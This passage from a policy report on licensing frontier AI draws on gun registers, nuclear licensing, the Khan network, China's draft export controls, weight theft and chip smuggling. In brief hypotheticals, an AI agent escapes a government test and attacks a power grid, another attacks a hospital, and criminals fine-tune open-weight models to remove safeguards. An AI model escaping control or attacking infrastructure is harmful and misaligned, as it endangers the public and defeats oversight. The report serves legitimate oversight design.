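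These comparisons aren't experiments. New Zealanders who already had a license may be unusually willing to follow gun laws, and the three American registers covered weapons the state had just banned. Still, an AI regulator could copy the easy parts. It should publish clear definitions well before the deadline. If a developer discovers it has crossed the threshold and comes forward before officials find it, the regulator should let it register late without a penalty.

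Gun makers also found ways around the laws. Jacobs describes manufacturers who changed the look of their rifles just enough to escape New York's ban, though the new models worked identically. A developer that keeps a powerful model's training compute just below 10^26 operations would be doing much the same thing.

### The machine-gun register

The best example of a gun register that owners obey is the American one for machine guns. The National Firearms Act of 1934 required registration and put a $200 tax on each sale, roughly the price of a new Thompson submachine gun at the time. Under a 1986 law, private citizens can own only machine guns that were lawfully registered before May 19 of that year. They can legally trade about 176,000 of these guns, which often sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. A buyer must submit fingerprints and wait for federal approval before taking the gun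 home.

Machine gun owners have a strong reason to want to be on the register, because a registered gun is valuable, while an unregistered one has no legal buyers and can bring its owner ten years in prison. Registered machine guns are involved in very few crimes.

The register works much less well against people who make their own machine guns. A small, cheap device can turn an ordinary pistol into one. Federal agents recovered 814 such devices from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021, and nobody knows how many more there are. A register of expensive, factory-made weapons can be almost complete and still miss most of the danger once somebody finds a cheap way to make the same kind of weapon.

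### When registering means confessing to a crime

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register a weapon if registering would incriminate them. Police had caught Miles Haynes with an unregistered short-barreled shotgun, a weapon covered by the National Firearms Act of 1934. People who had obtained such weapons legally were already in the records, so the duty to register fell almost entirely on those who had broken the law. Local prosecutors could see the filings, so registering would have amounted to a confession, which the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to make.

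Oddly, this gave criminals a defense that law-abiding owners who forgot the paperwork did not have. Congress fixed the act later that year. It required the maker, importer or seller, rather than the recipient, to register the weapon, and barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offense. It also offered a one-month amnesty, during which people registered tens of thousands of weapons. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in 1971.

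Illinois gun owners also worried that registering would incriminate them. The state's lawyers answered that registration was a "voluntary benefit" that exempted owners from penalties, and that the prospect of prosecution for what they filed was "not real", according to Capitol Fax's *Lost in the weapons registry coverage is the actual assault weapons ban* (2024).

An AI company couldn't use the defense in *Haynes*. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it ruled that a company's president and sole shareholder must hand over its records even if they incriminate him personally. A manager can still refuse to testify, but the company must then find someone else to answer on its behalf.

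A person who trains a model without a company does have the privilege against self-incrimination, but that defense would probably fail against an ordinary AI register, because training a model is legal and the register isn't aimed at suspected criminals. Partly on similar grounds, the Supreme Court in 1971 upheld a California law that required drivers in accidents to stop and give their names. The defense would be more likely to succeed if Congress banned unlicensed training and then ordered anyone who had already trained an unlicensed model to register it. Congress could avoid this problem by promising, as it did in 1968, not to use the filing against the person who made it.

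### Whether AI developers resemble gun owners

Frontier developers in 2026 are much less likely than gun owners to escape notice. The training run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips for 58 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. Someone has to sell or rent the chips, supply the electricity and pay the engineers.

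| What affects compliance | Assault weapons | Tradable machine guns | Frontier training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to track | Tens of thousands to a million in one state | About 176,000 | Perhaps ten companies |
| Cost | Often about $1,000 | Often tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Ease of hiding | Fits in a closet | Fits in a closet | Fills a data center |
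| Who else knows | Perhaps family and a dealer | Seller and federal officials | Staff, suppliers and investors |
| Reward for registering | The gun stays legal | The gun keeps its resale value | The company can sell openly |

Machine guns are as easy to hide as AR-15s, so size alone can't explain the difference in compliance. The chance of being noticed and the reward for registering seem to matter more. Both currently favor an AI register, because a company that wants investors and large customers has to convince their lawyers that it obeys the law.

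A large project is also hard to keep secret because many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about an unregistered model has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. Officials then have about a 5 percent chance of hearing about it that year if five people know, and about an 87 percent chance if 200 know. Colleagues influence one another, so a loyal team could keep a secret longer than this suggests, but a small team will nearly always find it easier.

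Cheaper training would make unregistered AI developers harder to find. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in two years renting the chips to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations would cost about $1.6 million, which thousands of firms could afford. In a little under five years, someone could train such a model in a month on eight chips, which would fit in a basement. Progress may slow well before then. If it doesn't, the regulator, like the Cook County sheriff, will have no practical way to find most of the people breaking the law.

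Public anger could move AI policy in the same direction. Hobbyists who share open-weight models might see registration as the start of a ban, as many gun owners did. A register that covers only a few large companies gives hobbyists little reason to fear this.

### Checking the register against cloud records

A regulator can look for developers who don't come forward. Connecticut considered comparing its list of people who had passed background checks to buy military-style rifles with its list of registered owners. "They could send them a letter," Mike Lawlor, the state's top criminal justice official, told Haar. AI regulators could similarly compare the customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power, with the list of registered developers.

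*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules like those that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies would check the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. They already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's total operations without looking at its data.

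Officials could check the register only if cloud companies reported every customer above the threshold, not just suspicious ones. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours on a chip performing 10^15 operations per second. If the investment firm in the earlier example rented that much chip time from one company, the company would name it in the report. An official could then see that the firm wasn't on the register and write to it, and the firm would have to file or explain why the law doesn't apply to it.

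The firm could avoid being reported by renting 7 million chip-hours from each of four cloud companies. Egan and Heim accept that the companies would need to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent this. The simplest solution is to send all the reports to one office and set the reporting threshold well below the registration threshold. Setting it at a tenth of the registration threshold would catch the split run, but also any customer that used about 320 chips all year. Many of those customers would be forecasting the weather, designing drugs or answering chatbot users' questions, and officials couldn't tell from billing records alone which ones were training a model.

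Cloud reports also miss developers that own their chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the rules could extend to large technology companies' internal computing, but leave the details to further research. Companies like Google are easy to find anyway. A rich, secretive laboratory with its own data center is harder to find, but President Biden's order, since revoked, would have covered it by requiring reports of large computing clusters. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have helped less, because it would have required American cloud companies to report only foreign customers' training runs.

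Congress should require cloud companies to report their largest customers to whichever office keeps the register. It could also forbid them to rent a very large cluster for AI training until the customer shows a registration number. Developers would then need to register to get chips, much as the owner of a machine gun needs registration paperwork to sell it.

### What an incomplete register can still do

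Critics of gun registers usually object that only law-abiding people sign up. Mauser cites studies from Australia, Britain and Canada in which only 8 to 16 percent of the guns used in homicides had ever been registered or legally owned. Mauser also warns that a police officer at the door can't trust a record showing no guns in the house. Canada's police chiefs replied that a record showing a gun can still be useful, for example when a court orders officers to take it away.

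The same is true of an AI register. If every registered developer denies having built an AI agent that is attacking a hospital, officials still can't tell whether someone unregistered built it or one of the registered developers is wrong or lying.

The best reply to the objection is that failing to register is an offense, so officials can act before anyone gets hurt. Lawlor admitted to Connecticut Public (2014) that the state did not know how many illegal guns remained and would not look for them, but said, "if you get caught with it, you're in a lot of trouble." RNZ (2026) reports that police in New Zealand can similarly bring charges for breaking the rules of the country's gun register.

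This matters more for AI than for guns, because it is much easier to prove that a developer failed to register than that its model is dangerous. A cloud bill and the register could be enough. But New York's small daily fine won't stop a developer that wants to stay hidden, so officials should also be able to order an unregistered developer to pause its training run and secure the weights until it has registered and answered their questions.

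## Blocking secret suppliers: evidence from nuclear licensing

Governments control nuclear technology much more strictly than guns, which makes it a good test of whether licensing can stop a determined buyer or seller. Licensed reactor operators and hospitals mostly follow the rules. But American investigators have obtained licenses for fake companies, and the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear equipment to three countries, partly through deals that needed no license.

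### What a nuclear license covers

In the United States, a power company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval for a reactor's site, design and operation, and the people who operate the reactor need their own licenses. Hospitals, builders and oil companies need a license to hold radioactive material, which they use to treat cancer or look for cracks in metal. Each license limits the type and amount of material its holder may have. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) reports about 22,000 of these materials licenses, of which the commission administered about 4,400 and 34 states administered the rest.

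The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, sorts radioactive material into five categories. Category 3 starts at an amount large enough to injure someone permanently, category 2 at 10 times that amount, and category 1 at 1,000 times.

The American rules are strict for category 1 and 2 material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) requires companies to report whenever they make, transfer, receive or dispose of it, and to compare the official records with their actual stock every year. The commission's later rules, *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013), cover staff background checks and security during use and transport.

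These controls work fairly well for known license holders. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990, or about one a year. In April 2019, for example, a technician stole three devices from a workplace in Arizona, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested the technician. A license can't rule out a dishonest employee, but it lets the regulator know who should have the material and how much.

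### Licenses for companies that didn't exist

GAO has tested how easily an outsider could get a license under this system. In February 2007 its investigators sent nearly identical applications from two fake companies, one to the commission and one to a state regulator. The commission's examiner phoned with corrections and asked the company to certify that it would return its equipment to its office between jobs. The investigators faxed the certification, though the company had no office, and the license arrived about four weeks after they applied. The state examiner said she would visit the other company before issuing a license, so the investigators withdrew that application.

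The investigators then altered the license so that it seemed to allow unlimited purchases. Two suppliers agreed to sell them equipment containing, in total, a category 3 amount of radioactive material. One supplier offered a discount for buying more. A representative of one supplier said the company looked at a faxed copy of the license but didn't check it with the commission.

The commission suspended this kind of licensing when it learned of the test. On June 12, 2007, it issued new guidance to help examiners decide when to visit an applicant. It later required a visit to every unknown applicant and told examiners to stop presuming good faith.

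GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a harder test of the new system. Investigators set up three fake companies, rented an empty space for each and did nothing to make the spaces look like businesses. Officials visited all three. At the first, they asked for a state business license that the company didn't have, and they couldn't verify the safety officer's invented work history. At the second, they would not approve anything until they saw a working site with secure storage. The third company promised to build the facilities and hire the staff later, and the official gave it a license at the end of the visit.

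| Test | Applications | Licenses obtained | Material involved | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 1 | Sellers agreed to supply a category 3 amount in total | Suspended licensing, then required visits to unknown applicants |
| Published in 2016 | 3 | 1 | Sellers agreed to supply a category 2 amount in total | Retrained inspectors and asked offices to review their own work |
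| Published in 2022 | None, because investigators forged licenses | None | Sellers shipped a category 3 amount | Worked on a rule to verify licenses, but dropped it in 2024 |

Five applications, two of which won licenses, are too few to show how often a fake company would succeed. The results do show that a visit helps only if the visitor asks hard questions. The regulator that granted the license in the later test had a satisfactory rating in every area, while one of the two that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

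The weakness at the point of sale should have been easier to fix. Sellers of category 1 and 2 material must confirm a buyer's license with the regulator, but sellers of category 3 material can rely on a copy of the license. In 2009 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed tracking category 3 material too, and the commissioners split two to two. In December 2022 the staff proposed that sellers verify category 3 licenses, either electronically or by contacting the regulator. The commissioners were "unable to reach a decision", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), and the commission abandoned the rule. The NRC's *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct Material Use* (2026) proposes to reduce the burden of licensing.

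An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. A customer could show a cloud company a false registration number, so the company should have to check the number with the office that issues them. GAO's investigators also reached a more dangerous total amount of radioactive material by ordering from two sellers that didn't know about each other. A developer could similarly split a training run among cloud companies.

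### How Khan acquired the technology

GAO's investigators needed at least a forged license, but Khan's suppliers often needed no license at all. The equipment in Khan's case was the centrifuge, a machine that can enrich uranium for a power plant or a bomb.

Khan began work in May 1972 at FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. FDO was the main subcontractor to the Dutch branch of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). After suspicions arose in 1975, FDO moved him to another position, and he soon left for Pakistan. A British member of Parliament defended Urenco in the House by saying that Khan had never worked for it (Hansard, 1979). That was true, but Khan had gained access to the technology through FDO.

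A Dutch government inquiry couldn't prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret information, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained such information through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. Dutch law already required a license to export listed strategic goods. Hansard records a British minister telling Parliament that, after the affair, the Dutch government planned to add documents about the technology of those goods to the list. That suggests the old list had covered equipment but not blueprints, though even a broader list could not have covered what Khan remembered.

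In Pakistan, Khan took charge of the enrichment project and bought parts from European companies. From 1976 a Dutch company, Van Doorne Transmissie, sent more than 6,000 steel tubes to Pakistan without an export license. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that a Dutch official admitted steel tubing didn't generally need one. The Dutch government expected traders to apply anyway if they knew goods might have a nuclear use, and it had warned Van Doorne orally and in writing to stop. The company's manager replied that they were common tubes that anyone could order.

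A court acquitted the company in 1984. According to Slijper, prosecutors couldn't prove that the company had developed the tubes specifically for centrifuges. A conviction therefore depended on what the company had designed the tubes for, even though the danger came from how the buyer would use them.

Some goods did need a license, but the penalties were weak. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since university, shipped an American measuring instrument in 1983 after officials warned him that it needed a license. A court sentenced him to a year in prison, but an appeals court reduced this to a suspended sentence of six months and a fine of about $10,500. Slebos kept supplying Pakistan. In December 2005 another court convicted him of five more export violations and sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended.

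### From buyer to seller

By the 1980s Khan had surplus equipment, because Pakistan was moving to a newer design and he had ordered more parts than the country needed. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, explains how he and his foreign partners began to sell abroad and dates his contacts with Iran to the mid-1980s. North Korea later received about two dozen centrifuges, probably on chartered Pakistani air force flights.

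Export licensing did little to stop these sales, because Pakistan's government had given Khan great freedom to run a secret weapons program. IISS concluded that officials should have known what he was doing and probably knew more than they admitted, but that he made most of the deals on his own initiative. A licensing office can hardly control a supplier whom the state shields from ordinary questions. Pakistan did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2004, the year Khan confessed on television.

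Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant, and the network bought equipment for the plant from companies and workshops. Most of these suppliers weren't secret nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) lists 13 countries with businesses or other organizations involved in making or shipping the equipment. Two of these countries illustrate different reasons licensing failed.

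In Malaysia, a Dubai-based businessman named B.S.A. Tahir arranged for a factory with about 30 staff to make metal parts. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision covering these parts, according to the country's Inspector General of Police (2004). Experts at the licensing board looked at photographs of the parts and couldn't say for certain what they were for.

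There is some reason for caution about the police report that cleared the factory's managers, because the Taipei Times (2008) reported that the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent company. Still, if nuclear experts couldn't identify the parts, a customs officer would have had little chance of recognizing them.

South Africa did have a licensing law that covered the work throughout, but nobody applied for a licence, so officials had no chance to refuse one. In September 2007 Gerhard Wisser, the managing director of an engineering firm there, pleaded guilty to making equipment for Libya's plant between 1999 and 2003 and trying to export it. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a September 2004 raid in which police found the equipment packed in 11 freight containers outside Johannesburg. By then Libya had abandoned its program. The South African Council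 for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007) reported that Wisser received suspended prison terms and three years of supervision, and agreed to give up €2.8 million and 6 million rand.

Libya itself had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. It failed to report several uranium imports between 1985 and 2002. Inspectors later found that none of the material Libya had declared had gone to a forbidden use, so the system had accounted for that material correctly while a secret program went on for two decades.

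### The seizure of the BBC China

On October 4, 2003, authorities searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers bound for Libya that held about 25,000 centrifuge parts. The Malaysian factory had sent its products to a trading company in Dubai, and Tahir had sent them on. Dubai was the most important stop on the route but had the weakest controls, because the United Arab Emirates didn't pass a general export-control law until 2007.

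American and British intelligence agencies had been following the network, and their work led to the seizure. No licensing office had noticed a suspicious application. But Tahir told Malaysian police that other equipment on the same ship had continued to Libya, and that he had arranged another delivery two weeks later. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons program.

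### What governments added afterward

Governments made more use of "catch-all" controls, which require a company to get a license for unlisted goods if it knows, or officials tell it, that they are meant for a weapons program. The United States and the European Union had introduced such rules in the 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, added one to its guidelines in 2004. If the Netherlands had had such a rule in the 1970s, its written warnings to Van Doorne could have made a license mandatory, however ordinary the tubes were. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is a similar kind of control.

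Catch-all controls still depend on somebody knowing the buyer's purpose, so they would have done little in Malaysia, where the staff believed the story about oil and gas.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, a direct response to weak laws in places like Dubai. It requires every country to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials, goods that pass through its ports, and the brokers who arrange deals. Fitzpatrick (2007), editor of the IISS study *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, called the resolution the first universal duty to adopt export controls, but regretted that it set no common standards. Fitzpatrick added that many countries still lacked such laws, even more hadn't put them into practice, and only a few enforced them with thorough investigations and strict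 penalties.

Governments also relied more on intelligence. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, countries cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. The IAEA began asking manufacturers to voluntarily report strange inquiries. Fitzpatrick thought this was promising because a company may hear from a secret buyer before any government does.

Punishment remained rare. Investigators had publicly identified about 40 people who worked with Khan, but by 2007 only three of his foreign accomplices had been convicted and imprisoned, according to IISS. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* cites a European intelligence report that middlemen and front companies for Iran, Syria and Pakistan kept approaching high-technology firms after the network's exposure. The risk of prison was still too small to deter a supplier who stood to make a large profit.

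### What carries over to AI

Libya's program gives some idea of how long scarce parts can delay a nuclear effort. Libyan officials first met Khan in January 1984. Almost 20 years later, after Libya had ordered equipment for 10,000 centrifuges of the newer type, it still had no working plant, and some essential parts had never arrived. Each missing part required another supplier and another shipment, which gave someone another chance to notice the program.

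A finished AI model needs no such supply chain. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals the weights can copy them perfectly and run the model on a single server with enough memory. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some about weapon design, was also easy to spread because it was in electronic form. But unlike someone with a copied model, a buyer of that information still had to build what it described.

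Training a large new model is more like building an enrichment plant, because it takes thousands of scarce chips. Smugglers already move some of these chips across borders, but a developer buying thousands still depends on suppliers. Licensing can use those suppliers as checkpoints if the law covers them as well as the developer.

A catch-all rule would help here too. It could require a cloud company to get permission before serving any customer that it knew, or that officials had told it, was training an unlicensed frontier model, even if the customer kept each rental below the reporting threshold. But a cloud company may know as little about its customer's purpose as the Malaysian factory did, so the rule should not replace automatic reports of large rentals.

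Officials watching chip orders would also get more false alarms than those watching centrifuge orders, because large chip orders often have an ordinary purpose, while a country with no nuclear industry has little reason to order 10,000 centrifuges.

### How much credit licensing deserves

Despite Khan's network, few countries have built nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. A supporter of AI licensing could reasonably argue that a licensing system can succeed even if some suppliers evade it.

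Licensing explains only part of that success. Fitzpatrick names 12 countries that tried to buy nuclear technology secretly, but does not claim that all of them wanted weapons. Five of the 12 built a bomb: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. War and inspections ended Iraq's program, and Libya gave up its own after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Brazil and Argentina settled their rivalry. Many other countries could have built weapons but never did, often because they had American protection or had promised in a treaty not to.

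The strongest argument for licensing and export controls is that they delayed weapons programs. Fitzpatrick argues that such controls can't remove the demand for weapons, but can make illegal sales too risky and expensive for most suppliers. The length of the delay varied a lot. According to IISS, Pakistan needed only ten years to become able to produce a weapon, even after Western countries had withdrawn their help. Libya, with much less industry and expertise, didn't come close in twice that time. Nobody can calculate exactly how much licensing contributed, but it probably explains more of the delay in countries that wanted a bomb than of the restraint in countries that didn't.

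That makes the nuclear record less encouraging for AI, because most governments never tried to build a bomb, while many governments and companies want the most capable AI models they can get. Delay also helps less with AI, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a group needs. Licensing could still provide time to fix software flaws or prepare defenses against biological attacks, but governments would have to use that time quickly.

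## Reaching foreign developers, stolen models and secret projects

A court in New York can fine a company that has offices, customers or bank accounts in its jurisdiction. Many foreign laboratories have few of these there, and thieves, smugglers and foreign armies will ignore the court.

### Models from abroad

New York's register covers foreign companies on the same terms as American ones. Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the threshold, would have to file if it sold New Yorkers access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe likewise has the same duties as a French one, and it usually has to appoint a representative there. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

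The European Commission's guidelines treat putting weights on a public download site as offering the model in the EU. A developer can exclude Europe by saying so clearly in its license terms, as Meta did for companies based there when it released Llama 4 in 2025. If a company then builds the excluded model into a product for Europeans, that company takes over the developer's duties.

The compute threshold in New York's law will exclude some strong foreign models. Suppose a Chinese model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but about a seventh of New York's.

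If a foreign developer ignores the law, officials can still pressure the American companies that host its model or process its payments. That could stop the developer from selling access, but copies of an open-weight model would stay in use even if a court ordered Hugging Face to remove the files.

The computing power to run such a copy is easy to rent. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of about 16 advanced chips. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each costs about $32 an hour.

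### China's draft export controls

China's government has far more control over Chinese developers than any American regulator does. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not selling foreigners access to one through an app, a website or a programming interface.

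The rules for models include a compute threshold, but a model can also be restricted on other grounds. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on what the state calls "important data" are also restricted, whatever their size, and that the ministries would ban the export of models trained on "core data".

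The draft exempts technology that is already public. Rong applied the rules to four leading models:

| Model | Test it meets | Are the weights public? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Public version exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Public version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
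| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Needs permission for transfers abroad |

New open-weight releases would also be easy to license. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval more or less on filing. This is backward for limiting catastrophic misuse, because a company would face a real review before installing a secret model in one foreign customer's data center but could publish the same model to the whole world almost at once.

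The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable companies and inventions Chinese. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April. The commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, and the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. But it is unclear how these controls would apply to a general-purpose model that is very good at both tasks.

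The ranking test has a different weakness. It always covers ten models, however dangerous the rest are. If models keep improving, the eleventh-best model of 2028 could be much more dangerous than today's best, and the test would leave it out.

China already has a temporary register. Under the Ministry of Commerce's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. By October 22, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to publish and license their technology abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The companies did not immediately comment.

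Beijing could still become stricter. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control, citing a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called for both. If China decided to review dangerous models before publication, that would probably do more to limit open-weight misuse than anything New York could add to its form.

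### Matching licenses between countries

If every major AI country required similar licenses, a developer would gain less by moving abroad. Countries could achieve this by copying the same rules. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a template from the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes that each country license three activities: training a model with more than 10^25 operations, running a data center above 10^17 operations per second, and building applications on a licensed model.

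The data-center threshold is very low. About 100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach it, yet they would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it harder to split a run among small data centers, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary companies.

Governments that pass matching laws may not enforce them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify whole jurisdictions, as existing bodies do for aviation and money-laundering standards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield prefers an agency closer to the IAEA, which would monitor individual companies and computing clusters and might eventually inspect them. It would also help member countries share the benefits of AI.

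Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to give countries a reason to join. Only countries whose oversight met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would make random checks that chips were still where their owners said they were. Later, the chips might contain features that help with monitoring.

A few governments could deny chips to a country that refused oversight, because few companies are involved in producing them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have six to 59 manufacturers each.

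China is the obvious difficulty. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so an offer of more chips in exchange for inspections might interest the Chinese government. But American officials would have to trust that the inspections worked, and Chinese officials would have to trust the United States not to cut off the supply later. Belfield also admits that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and they have since done so.

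The two governments made a small start in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne. Even without licenses or inspections, they could use the channel to warn each other that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

### What thieves have taken

None of the best-documented thefts and leaks from AI companies involved a foreign government stealing a leading model's weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them.

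Model weights have leaked through people who had permission to use them. This happened with Meta's LLaMA, and in 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral posted one of Mistral's older models online. A license that covers only the developer's own computers would not address such leaks, so licenses should also require partners who receive the weights to protect them equally well.

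We can't tell from these cases how often thieves succeed, because a competent spy leaves few traces and a company may keep a theft quiet. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would help with the second problem, because it includes a duty to report stolen weights.

The bill is weaker on prevention. A large developer would have to explain how it protects unpublished weights, but the text itself doesn't set a level of protection. A license could use the scale that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2024. It has five security levels, and Belfield describes how they apply:

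- Level 3 would probably stop organized criminals and dishonest employees.
- Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by states, and a company would probably need its own government's intelligence agencies to help it reach them.

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met even level 3. Companies have improved since then. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a company's alarms went off whenever more than 10 gigabytes left those systems in a day, a thief would need 50 days to copy a 500-gigabyte model without setting them off, which would give the company time to discover the break-in.

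Congress should require level 3 for every frontier model and a higher level for models that could substantially help with weapons or major cyberattacks. In February, Anthropic backed away from its promise on weight security, which shows why Congress can't expect a company to pay for that security alone.

After a theft, the law can do little beyond warning possible victims and charging any thief whom police manage to arrest.

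### Secret work at home and in government

A company hiding a large training run, a criminal group using somebody else's model and a government program may all be secret, but they call for different responses.

A company running a secret project needs thousands of chips and many employees, so cloud records and whistleblowers offer a good chance of finding it. Belfield describes another check for data centers, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. This check wouldn't expose a data center the auditor doesn't know about.

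A criminal group can rent 16 chips, download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, without having to train a model from scratch. No register of developers would record any of this. A company can search its logs and close the group's accounts if the group uses its chatbot, but when the group runs its own copy of a model, nobody else has the logs, and police have to investigate it like any other criminal group.

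These laws exclude most government programs by design. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The FRONTIER Act excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company that builds a hacking model for the Pentagon could leave the risks of the Pentagon's lawful use out of its safety framework. The company would still have to report the theft of the model's weights. But the bill might not cover a model that an agency trained for itself and used only in secret at all, because it applies to models made available or used in commerce.

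The exclusion is sensible in part, because a commerce official shouldn't be able to suspend a military operation on the grounds that it might kill more than 50 people. But the wording is too broad. If an agency lawfully tested an AI agent that then escaped and attacked a power grid, the government could argue that the exclusion applies because the danger came from lawful federal activity. Congress should exclude only harm that the military lawfully intends, not accidents. It could also require agencies to report their own frontier training runs to the congressional committees that already oversee secret programs.

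Belfield suggests training frontier models in highly secure facilities, as part of a joint public-private project that the United States would run with its allies. This might prevent many model thefts and make a government program more open to allies. Governments would also be regulating their own project, so it would need inspectors who don't report to its managers.

A foreign military program is beyond any domestic license. Other countries can deny it chips, watch it with intelligence agencies or negotiate.

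### Smuggled chips

Denying chips to foreign developers works only if chips sold elsewhere aren't smuggled to them. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second at full speed, 140,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over eight days. The estimate is very uncertain, and the smuggled chips were probably scattered among many buyers.

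Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

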